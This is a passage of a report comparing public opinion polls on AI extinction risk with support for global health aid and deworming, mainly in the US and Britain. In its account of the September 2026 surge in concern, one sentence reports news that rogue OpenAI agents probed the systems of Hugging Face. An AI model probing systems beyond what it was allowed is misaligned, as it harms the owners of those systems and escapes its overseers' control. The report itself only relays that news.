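These results give some support to Shulman and Thornley's position, since respondents ranked preventing extinction above road safety, but they ranked it well below healthcare and poverty. The list did not specify whose health or poverty it meant, and because it also included transport and homelessness, most people probably thought of problems in their own country. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how they would prioritise global health programmes such as deworming.

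Respondents also disagreed sharply about extinction, which the average doesn't show. Its ranks had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.73, the largest of any issue on the list. Random ranking would have given about 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom. A campaign could achieve a good deal with a committed minority of that size, even though the average voter would rather improve schools.

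Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities by reasoning with them in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. One group first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The comparison made extinction look larger, and the median chance of extinction this group required before making its prevention the top priority was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But when choosing whether to spend limited resources on extinction risks or on healthcare, education, law and order, transport and homelessness, they answered almost the same way as the control group.

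In a second experiment with 568 people, half received training in multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do, the method behind Bostrom's case for preventing extinction. The training took 10 to 15 minutes, and 85% of trainees got at least two of three practice problems right. It did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction, but it made them think extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5% compared with 12% in the control group.

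Coleman and colleagues infer from this that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Their figures suggest that arguments do little to change people's priorities, but that answers depend a lot on how the question is asked. Both experiments used a scale from −3 (strongly favouring work on current problems) to +3 (strongly favouring work on extinction risks). The control group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. People in the first experiment answered just after imagining a danger that would certainly kill everyone if it struck, while those in the second had just estimated how likely extinction was. The difference between the two control groups is more than ten times as large as the effect of either lesson.

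In the 2022 survey, 92% of the American respondents thought humanity could take steps that would reduce the risk at least slightly, so doubt that anything can be done does not explain the low ranking. They may, however, have doubted that charities could take those steps. Respondents in the 2024 study rated how able different groups were to reduce the risk meaningfully, and on a scale of 1 to 7 they gave governments 5.78, companies 4.87 and non-profit organisations 3.90. If people think the same way about AI, this would help to explain why support for donations to reduce AI risk is so low in Pulse, and it would make the Pulse ratings a poor guide to support for government action.

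### Why some people reject the 2023 statement

People who disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement often do so because they think other problems matter more. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans in 2023 and asked them to explain their answers. They sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could count under more than one:

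- 36% said that other priorities were more important.
- 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 22% said that AI was not a threat yet.
- 9% said that people would keep AI under control, and another 9% mentioned its benefits.
- 5% thought AI incapable of doing such harm, often because it has no feelings or consciousness.

The largest group is about 11% of the sample. Many of its members were responding to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Some respondents evidently took "alongside" to mean that the dangers were equal. Even so, several of those who disagreed said that AI needed monitoring or careful use.

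Apart from the risks listed in the statement, people most often named climate change as a competing priority. Of the comments that Rethink Priorities published, one mentioned famine and none mentioned health in poor countries. Campaigners who prepare for the objection that AI risk distracts from malaria or parasitic worms may find that voters ask about climate change instead.

Younger people were more likely to cite other priorities. Of those below the median age of 30, 43% did so, against 28% of those above it. Alexander's warning that AI could kill anyone under about fifty should appeal most to this younger group, but it would not answer the objection that climate change will kill them sooner. The age difference came from a search for patterns in a small, unweighted sample, so it needs confirming. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, and someone who finds the idea of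 an AI disaster silly may write that there are more pressing issues.

### Surveys that make people choose

There appears to be no published survey in which people divide a fixed sum between AI risk and global health, or must pick one of them. Pulse respondents did not have to choose between the causes, and people readily endorse rival positions when they don't have to choose. In the first wave, Rethink Priorities asked how far people agreed with two statements: that advanced AI could seriously endanger humanity, and that present problems such as biased algorithms deserved more attention than speculative harms. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other (correlation 0.49), even though the second reads like an objection to the first.

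A British survey on global poverty and climate change found that comparing causes directly can reverse the order given by separate ratings. SoGive, a charity research group, worked with Rethink Priorities to survey 502 people for *older people may place less moral value on the far future*. Asked about each cause separately, respondents said they were more likely to donate to a charity for global poverty (4.01 out of 7) than to one for climate change (3.60), and they expected the poverty donation to do slightly more good. But on a single scale with poverty at one end and climate change at the other, 37% leaned towards climate change and 25% towards poverty, a slight overall preference for climate change. Global health's lead over AI risk in Pulse is small enough that a forced choice could plausibly reverse it, or it could make the lead much larger.

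SoGive also asked people to choose between saving one person now and saving various numbers of people 500 years from now. When asked in general terms, respondents had tended to agree both that future generations matter equally and that people in need today should come first. When they had to choose, 218 people consistently preferred saving a thousand people in the future to saving one today, while 91 (18% of the sample) consistently preferred saving the one person today. The sample was fairly young, and older respondents leaned more towards the present. The thousand-to-one ratio also strongly favoured the future option.

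## Polls on government aid for global health

Americans rate global health a little above AI risk as a charitable cause, but those ratings don't measure how much tax money they would spend on it. In 2025, the Trump administration ended most programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had delivered most of the health aid that America gave directly to other countries, and the British government cut its aid budget to pay for defence. These decisions gave pollsters a reason to ask about government aid.

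### American opinion before and after the cuts

Foreign aid has long been unpopular in America, but it became less so after the administration cut it. In June 2025, 56% of adults thought the government spent too much on it, according to AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* (2025), a poll by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The figure was 69% in March 2023, according to AP's *Poll*, a news story about the survey. When Gallup asked a similar question in February 2026, 42% said "too much" and 31% said "too little" (*Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority*, 2026).

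The parties have also moved apart. In 2009, the last time Gallup asked before 2026, 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought America spent too much on aid. In 2026, 61% of Republicans still thought so, but 58% of Democrats thought it spent too little. Gallup suggests that Trump's cuts may explain the Democrats' change. If so, some Democrats may want roughly the same budget as before, and have changed their answer because the budget shrank.

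Support looks weaker when a poll asks about America's role without mentioning spending. Since 2016, KFF, a health research organisation, has asked what part the US should play in improving health in developing countries. KFF (2026) reported that the share of the public wanting a leading or major role fell from half in February 2025 to 45% in April 2026, the lowest on record. The fall came mainly from Democrats, whose support dropped from 69% to 58%. Republican support went from 32% to 35%, a change well within the margin of error, and independents stood at 42%. KFF doesn't explain why fewer Democrats wanted a leading or major role while, in Gallup's poll, they wanted more money for aid. They may not trust the present administration to lead.

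The campaign group ONE found the opposite trend. Its *Survey Finds Rising Support for Global Disease Funding in 2026* (2026) describes growing support in both parties for money to prevent disease abroad and treat HIV. Those purposes are more concrete than a "role", which could partly explain the different results, but ONE also campaigns for the funding it asks about. KFF has no such stake and selects its respondents at random, so its finding deserves more weight.

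Few Americans want to end aid entirely. KFF's February 2025 survey found that 13% of adults, and 28% of Republicans, thought the US had been spending too much and should stop altogether (KFF, 2025). Many more wanted to scale aid back.

### Why "foreign aid" polls worse than medicine

Many more people approve of aid when a pollster names something it pays for. For *Majorities of Americans Support Several*, Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues (2025) asked 3,605 adults on the Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel in March 2025 what the US should give aid for. In the table, each party includes independents who lean towards it.

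| Purpose of the aid | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and medical supplies | 83% | 77% | 91% |
| Food and clothing | 78% | 68% | 89% |
| Economic development | 63% | 46% | 80% |
| Strengthening democracy | 61% | 45% | 77% |
| Support and weapons for foreign militaries | 39% | 30% | 51% |
| Art and cultural activities | 34% | 15% | 54% |

These answers are consistent with the AP-NORC poll three months later, in which 79% of Republicans said the government spent too much on aid. Wike and colleagues asked whether the government should give aid such as medicine at all, while AP-NORC asked about the amount. If both polls are right, more than half of Republicans must think that America should send medicine to poor countries and that it spends too much on aid.

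The label "foreign aid" also covers weapons and art exhibitions, so people who object to those may judge the whole budget less favourably. In Verasight's *Foreign aid often competes with U.S. needs* (2025), 71% of 1,000 adults said that aid comes at least to some extent at the expense of people in need at home. People also suspect waste. In KFF's *Health Tracking Poll*, voters were more likely to see fraud in foreign aid than in the government's own health programmes.

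Naming health as a purpose of aid does not always raise support as much as the figure for medicine suggests. YouGov's *Foreign Aid* (2026) surveyed 1,048 citizens and found that 56% approved of aid for "health care", including 79% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans. That was just six points more than the 50% who supported foreign aid in general. "Health care" may make people think of insurance and hospitals, which Americans argue about at home, whereas "medicine and medical supplies" suggests physical goods. Wording is probably not the whole explanation, because YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, and drew its sample from volunteers.

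The highest support for global health aid comes from a poll for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds aid. In June 2026 the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 2,022 likely voters for the foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026). Of these, 54% viewed "foreign aid" favourably, but 84% supported global health programmes and 90% supported preventing disease outbreaks. Every purpose listed had at least two-thirds support, including countering China and Russia, which had the least.

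### What people think aid costs

Americans greatly overestimate the aid budget. KFF's respondents in February 2025 guessed, on average, that aid took 26% of federal spending. The true share is about 1%, and only 11% of respondents got it roughly right. Republicans guessed 31% and Democrats 23%, so the error is not confined to aid's opponents. Earlier surveys found similar errors. PBS's *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much* quotes an average guess of 31% from earlier KFF surveys, and IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, finds guesses of 20% to 25% across several decades. The Financial Times' *G7 citizens overstate foreign aid spending by 20 times, survey suggests* suggests that people in other rich countries make the same mistake. When YouGov asked which of four federal programmes cost the least, slightly more Americans chose Social Security,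 the state pension, than foreign aid.

KFF then told its respondents the true figure and asked again whether the US spent too much. The overall share saying "too much" fell from 58% to 34%, and the share saying "too little" rose from 11% to 28%. A KFF news release gives the figures by party after the correction, and each group's starting figure can be calculated from the reported fall.

| Saying "too much" | Before hearing the figure | After hearing it |
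|---|---|---|
| All adults | 58% | 34% |
| Republicans | 81% | 50% |
| Independents | 65% | 39% |
| Democrats | 29% | 15% |

Much of the opposition to aid comes from people overestimating how much the US spends on it. IGC notes that the share of the budget people think should go to aid is far larger than the share that actually does. Someone who believes aid takes up 25% of the budget and wants it cut to 10% is unknowingly asking for about ten times the real amount.

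But half of Republicans still thought 1% was too much, so ignorance can't fully explain their opposition. The correction also nudges people, because anyone who hears a surprisingly low number and is then asked the same question again can guess how the pollster expects their answer to change. KFF had no comparison group that heard a different fact. The choice of number matters too, because the same budget sounds trivial as 1% but not as $72 billion. According to Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid*, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents both figures and told them that the median taxpayer contributes about $60. It also told them that $16.1 billion a year went to global health, including treatment for HIV and malaria. According to the program's *Foreign Aid 2025* (2025), 64% would maintain or increase that health spending.

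Echelon found a much larger effect than KFF did. After hearing the 1% figure, only 12% of its respondents called the spending too high. By then they had already rated a list of appealing programmes and considered a proposal to spend 2%, which may have made 1% look modest. Over the whole survey, as respondents read about costs and successful projects, the share favourable to foreign aid rose from 54% to 70%. The higher figure may reflect several minutes of reading only the case for aid. Voters would also hear from opponents, and decades of published corrections have barely changed what Americans think aid costs.

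### The British decision to pay for defence out of aid

YouGov polled Britons on a more explicit trade-off. In 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, decided to cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income and spend the money on defence. *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026), by the country's aid watchdog, ICAI, examines the reduction. According to YouGov's *Britons support cutting overseas aid to increase defence spending*, 65% supported the plan and 20% opposed it. Support was highest among voters for Reform UK, a party of the populist right, at 91%, and among Conservatives, at 83%. It was also supported by 62% of Liberal Democrats and 61% of Labour voters. Support varied more by age than by party. Among those aged 18 to 24, 35% were in favour and 37% were opposed, while 86% of people over 65 were in favour.

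Aid gets more support in polls that leave out defence. The Development Engagement Lab, a long-running research project, found in January 2025 that 45% of the public wanted to keep aid at 0.5% of national income or raise it. Bond (2025), a network of British aid charities, reports that support then rose to 53% just after the cuts. Some of that rise may be due to the lower baseline, because keeping aid at its current level meant spending less after the cuts. *We need to explain better how vital British aid is* (2025), an article from the foreign policy institute Chatham House, attributes such differences to how pollsters present aid and its alternatives. This seems right, and polls that name an alternative are more useful for judging priorities.

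In the earlier poll, most Britons supported taking money for defence from the overseas aid budget as a whole, but most oppose taking it from health or schools at home. YouGov's *What are Britons willing to do to increase defence spending*, published about a year later, offered 12 ways to find the money. It found that 81% opposed cutting the National Health Service and 75% opposed cutting schools. Foreign aid was not among the options.

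By mid-2026 the British public had not demanded a reversal of the cut in aid. *The place of aid in an unstable world* (Pennacchietti, 2026), a survey for the British Foreign Policy Group, found that 36% wanted to spend more than 0.3% of national income on aid, 30% wanted to spend less, and 19% wanted to return to the old legal target of 0.7%. Among those aged 18 to 25, 51% wanted to spend more than 0.3%.

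### Deworming and other named programmes

None of these pollsters asked about deworming by name. The closest question was a British one about Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines for children in poor countries. More in Common's *Public’s priorities for aid post-cuts* found that the public backed the switch from aid to defence by more than two to one, yet 61% said the government should not cut Gavi. So did 46% of Reform voters, although they were the keenest on cutting aid overall. People who approve of a smaller aid budget may still want to protect particular programmes.

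In a More in Common focus group in Wolverhampton, voters who had switched from Labour to Reform said vaccines should be spared because vaccination abroad keeps disease out of Britain and is tried and tested. Deworming might be nearly as popular as vaccination, since it is cheap, treats children and consists of handing out medicine. But gut worms in Kenya pose little danger to people in Britain, and the claim that deworming raises incomes rests mainly on one experiment, so a campaign for it would have to rely more on compassion.

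Appeals to compassion persuade some people. Echelon found that 70% of American voters would support restoring aid after reading an estimate that the cuts could lead to over nine million deaths by 2030. Republicans, however, responded best to the general argument about national security, which 67% of them found convincing. KFF found that the share of Republicans who thought health aid helped to stop infectious diseases from reaching the US fell from 68% in 2016 to 49% in 2025.

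### How high a priority it is

Most voters approve of global health as a cause when it costs them little, but relatively few consider it a strong priority. In Gallup's February 2026 survey, the closest thing to a ranking, 61% of Americans said helping to reduce poverty and disease worldwide was "very important", placing it seventh of 11 foreign policy goals. Preventing terrorism came first at 83%, followed by stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 80%. The list did not include AI. Respondents could call every goal very important, so 61% probably overstates how many would put poverty and disease ahead of another goal.

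The main exception is Democrats, who ranked reducing poverty and disease among their top two goals. Fewer than half of Republicans thought it very important. This gap makes global health a more partisan cause than AI risk was in the Pulse surveys.

Foreign aid does worse when it competes with domestic priorities. In May 2026, YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026) found that 39% of respondents wanted to cut foreign aid and 28% wanted to increase it, while 72% wanted to spend more on veterans. Americans in focus groups for National Security Action's *Voters Are Conflicted About Foreign Aid* (2025) became more supportive of aid when they learned how little it costs, which fits the idea that they approve of it as long as it costs little.

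Attention to aid is also short-lived. In Britain, support for aid jumped in 2015 after newspapers printed a photograph of a drowned Syrian toddler, in 2020 when the government cut the aid budget, and in 2022 when Russia invaded Ukraine. Each time, it faded once aid left the news, according to *What does the UK public really think about aid* (2025). To match global health's political standing, AI risk would therefore need to win broad approval at low public expense, but wouldn't have to displace a cause that voters care deeply about. It would then be just as vulnerable when a government wanted to cut spending.

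Aid cuts can still be unpopular with a governing party's own members. Most Labour voters supported the aid cut when Starmer announced it, but a May 2026 poll of more than 1,000 Labour members found that 61% thought it went too far and 78% thought it had damaged the party's reputation, as reported in The Independent's *Starmer under pressure from Labour members over ‘damaging’ aid cuts* (2026).

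## Polls on AI extinction: how many worry and how many vote on it

Much as with health aid, many Americans take the danger of extinction from AI seriously when a pollster raises it, but few count it among the issues that matter most to them. The share who seem worried ranges from about one in six to nearly three in four, depending mainly on the question.

### Concern from 2023 to mid-2026

Regular polling on the subject began in the spring of 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. When YouGov repeated its question with 1,989 adults in November 2023, 43% were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 37% by March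 2025 and was back at 43% in June 2025, when YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens. With samples of about that size, a six-point rise is only just larger than chance would explain.

So concern did not rise steadily as AI improved. In April 2023, though, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If using AI had caused this concern, the national figure should have risen as chatbots spread over the next two years. More likely, the early users differed in some other way, such as being younger or following AI news more closely.

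Concern about AI in general rose sharply once and has changed little since. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. It stayed between 50% and 52% in each of the next three years, and was 52% in June 2026. Pew's question covers everything from lost jobs to faked videos, so it is weak evidence about fear of extinction, but the results suggest that the public formed a general view of AI early and kept it.

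Fear of extinction had changed little by early 2026. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% said they were. This was slightly below the figure for AI alone the previous June, even though respondents could also have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

### The surge of September 2026

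In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes the accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". The headline estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

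Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week. Coxon's resignation was one of several causes. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and the billionaire Elon Musk publicly called for slower development, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The same newspaper was also carrying reports that rogue OpenAI agents had probed the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. President Trump resisted calls to slow down, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

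Several pollsters measured opinion over the following weeks:

- On 13–15 September, the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI eventually destroying humanity. Within that group, 17% of all adults called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.
- On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development without stopping it.
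- On 24–28 September, AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow.
- On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the most striking result. It found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned.

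Much of the 30-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% from June 2025 comes from differences in the questions, so it does not show that fear rose by that much. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about systems that could *potentially threaten* survival, and a person can easily accept the second possibility while dismissing the first. Nearly all of Quinnipiac's respondents also took a side, with only about 2% giving no answer, whereas about 14% in YouGov's early 2026 survey on technology were neither concerned nor unconcerned.

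Comparing answers to the same question suggests a smaller rise. In 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. If moderates fell in between, the national figure was probably around half, which is higher than in any of YouGov's earlier polls but well short of 73%. Other measures barely changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. AP-NORC's 64% is lower than the 71% who had already told YouGov in May that AI was advancing too fast.

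About half of those in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Coxon's resignation may have drawn so much attention partly because a warning from someone who has just given up a job at an AI company is harder to explain as marketing.

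Worry was apparently growing outside the United States too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same series of warnings, but it was about AI's impact in general.

### Concerned, likely, or among the top three threats

These differences between questions matter when citing public opinion as a reason to fund work on AI risk. The polls below all concern extinction or human survival, but the share of people who seem to fear AI falls when respondents must state a firmer belief or compare AI with other dangers. The 27% comes from a poll of registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 16% comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

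| What people said | Pollster and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned about AI ending the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
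| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |

Some of the variation may reflect changes over time, but they aren't needed to explain the order. The word "concerned" is ambiguous, since one person may be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction because the outcome would be so terrible, while another who thinks it just as terrible is unconcerned because 1% seems low. A high figure for concern could therefore mean that many people expect a disaster or that many think one would be terrible.

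Asking whether extinction is likely removes that ambiguity, but people use the word "likely" loosely. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction in April 2023, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Since a quarter of respondents thought this of an alien invasion, the 44% for AI is weaker evidence of serious fear than it looks.

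People's answers also depend on the period they are asked about. Politico's respondents were thinking about what AI might do eventually. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Most of the people who expected a disaster thought it was a long way off, which gives them less reason to treat it as urgent. For Alexander's message that AI may kill the listener to work, people would have to expect the danger sooner as well as take it more seriously.

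The question that allows up to three answers comes closest to measuring priorities, because it makes people compare risks. In August 2025 YouGov asked it of 1,128 adult citizens. Nuclear war came first at 55%, followed by climate change at 34%, a pandemic at 26%, an asteroid at 22% and AI at 16%. An alien invasion got 2%. Having to compare removes most of the answers that people give lightly, but the question also misses some sincere fear, because anyone who considers AI the fourth most likely cause is not counted. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose AI (21% to 11%), which would make sense if people with longer to live felt the danger was more personal. But 49% of the younger group chose climate change, which fits Rethink Priorities' finding that young people often object to the 2023 statement because they think other problems are more pressing.

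Polls on extinction also mix two kinds of danger. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Alignment research mainly addresses the danger from autonomous agents. Human misuse overlaps with existential risk when it involves something like building a deadly virus, but it also includes fraud, surveillance and ordinary warfare. The 73% who are concerned about human survival must therefore include many who worry more about people misusing AI. They might well support strict rules for AI companies but see less point in funding research on whether an AI system shares human aims.

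### A party gap opens

In the Pulse surveys of 2024 and early 2025, Republicans and Democrats gave AI risk about the same rating as a cause, and other polls from that period had similar results. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, measured Americans' worry about 16 possible harms from AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the information Clearer Thinking had about its respondents explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

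More recent polling shows concern about AI ending humanity rising almost entirely among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

The table shows figures by party from other polls. The Politico poll compares 2024 Kamala Harris voters with 2024 Donald Trump voters.

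| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov (2026), May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
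| University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

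The small Republican lead in August 2025 may be due to chance or to the limit of three answers. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI.

By September 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on how strong a concern the pollster counted. The Wisconsin researchers counted everyone who thought AI was somewhat, mostly or very risky. About 85% of each party did, so this measure hides differences in intensity. YouGov's September figures include only people who called the risks very serious, and they show a 24-point gap. Republicans and Democrats can therefore agree that AI is risky but disagree about how serious the risks are.

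The two questions about speed suggest that the gap also grew over the summer, from five points in YouGov's poll to about 25 in AP-NORC's. The two pollsters used different panels, so the true change may be smaller. Republicans seem to have become less worried about the pace of AI just as the warnings peaked.

The most likely reason is that the parties' leaders had begun to take sides. Trump was dismissing fears of extinction and promoting AI as an economic priority, and Republicans who trust him may have followed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a shift that would fit this explanation. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the national figure stayed at about 46%. This reversal was complete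 before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings cannot have caused it, though they may have widened the division. However, none of these surveys tested what changed people's minds, and Democrats may distrust any powerful technology more when their opponents control the government that oversees it.

Democrats and Republicans have disagreed less about what to do about AI than about how dangerous it is. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control. A pause in development was more divisive. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits. Overall, 48% preferred to pause and 31% preferred to continue. Among Harris voters, 58% supported the pause,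 compared with 44% of Trump voters.

The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, called the lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking" and thought either party could gain by persuading voters that it had the right approach. Views on regulation still show little polarisation, but worry about AI is becoming more partisan. AI risk may not remain a less partisan cause than global health. The 24-point partisan gap over whether AI's risks are very serious is already about as wide as the 23-point gap KFF found in April 2026 over America's role in global health.

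### How few people put AI first

The Argument's poll is the most useful for judging salience because The Argument asked the same voters about extinction and about their priorities. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

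If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so without listing AI as a voting issue, only about 2% do both. That is roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction. The other 4% of voters who listed AI make up between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. These shares are rough because the poll figures are rounded, and the true overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3% of all voters. Even so, people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity seem hardly more inclined than others to make it a voting issue, and most of those who did list AI must have had other concerns about it.

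In June 2026, Pew found that 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in America over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In AP-NORC's poll, around eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and a similar share said the same about keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, put the loss of driving jobs first. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, but felt unable to do anything about where AI was heading.

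Data centres are another AI issue that concerns voters. Annenberg found that 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area, including 31% who were strongly opposed. By October 2026, data centres had become prominent in several major midterm races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. A voter who turns against a candidate over a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills, so a rise in AI's place on lists of important issues wouldn't by itself show that more people are voting on extinction.

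Jain attributes the gap between fear and priority to the lack of visible harm. Voters may see worrying possibilities, but the danger stays theoretical until it affects their own lives. The poll offers some support for this from a different area. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has gone furthest. Jain also compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the ruling.

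The comparison is a reasonable warning against treating 6% as a ceiling, but it has limits. The abortion ruling immediately affected identifiable people, and the two parties already held opposite positions on it. Extinction could not shift votes in this way, because nobody would be left to vote. Something smaller would have to make the danger feel real, such as an AI system causing many deaths. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that it might take a crisis.

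Another explanation is that people do not mean quite what they tell pollsters about extinction. In Politico's September poll, 17% of adults said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, almost three times the share of voters who had put AI in their top two issues in June. Coleman and colleagues' typical American respondent set a 30% threshold for making extinction the top priority. Anyone who truly believes extinction is almost certain should be well past that, unless they expect it to happen centuries from now. Some of the 17% may have changed their priorities over the summer. Others were probably using a dramatic answer to express a general dislike of AI.

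The September surge makes June's 6% out of date as a measure of attention, but September's headline results do not replace it. The Quinnipiac, Politico and AP-NORC figures come from questions about AI alone, so respondents did not have to choose it over other issues. Showing whether AI became a higher priority for voters as concern rose would take a poll that repeats a question like The Argument's, or an exit poll that lists AI alongside prices, immigration and health care. Ideally, the poll would also separate extinction from jobs and data centres. British support for foreign aid jumped whenever aid was in the news and faded soon afterwards, which suggests some caution about the September surge.

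Even a voter who puts AI first may have no clear way to vote on it. Voters switch parties over an issue only if they think the other party would handle it better. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better on the issue. Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI, at 67%, could still hurt Republicans, but it is hard to separate from disapproval of Trump in general.

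People support action on AI even though the issue has low salience. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Given four options for the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Shulman and Thornley's argument implies a similar pattern, in which few people demand a measure unprompted but many approve once someone proposes it. However, they proposed that governments spend money. A safety standard costs taxpayers very little, and people who would happily impose one on an unpopular industry might hesitate to fund a $10 billion research programme.

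Global health probably sways no more votes than AI risk, since it ranks only in the middle of Gallup's list of foreign policy goals. So there is no good reason to think that many voters would abandon a politician for preferring one cause to the other. A government could also pursue both, because the most popular measures on AI are rules for companies, which do not draw on the aid budget. Voters would have to choose between the two only if a government proposed to pay for AI safety with money that now buys vaccines or deworming pills.

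## Experiments on how the cause is named and described

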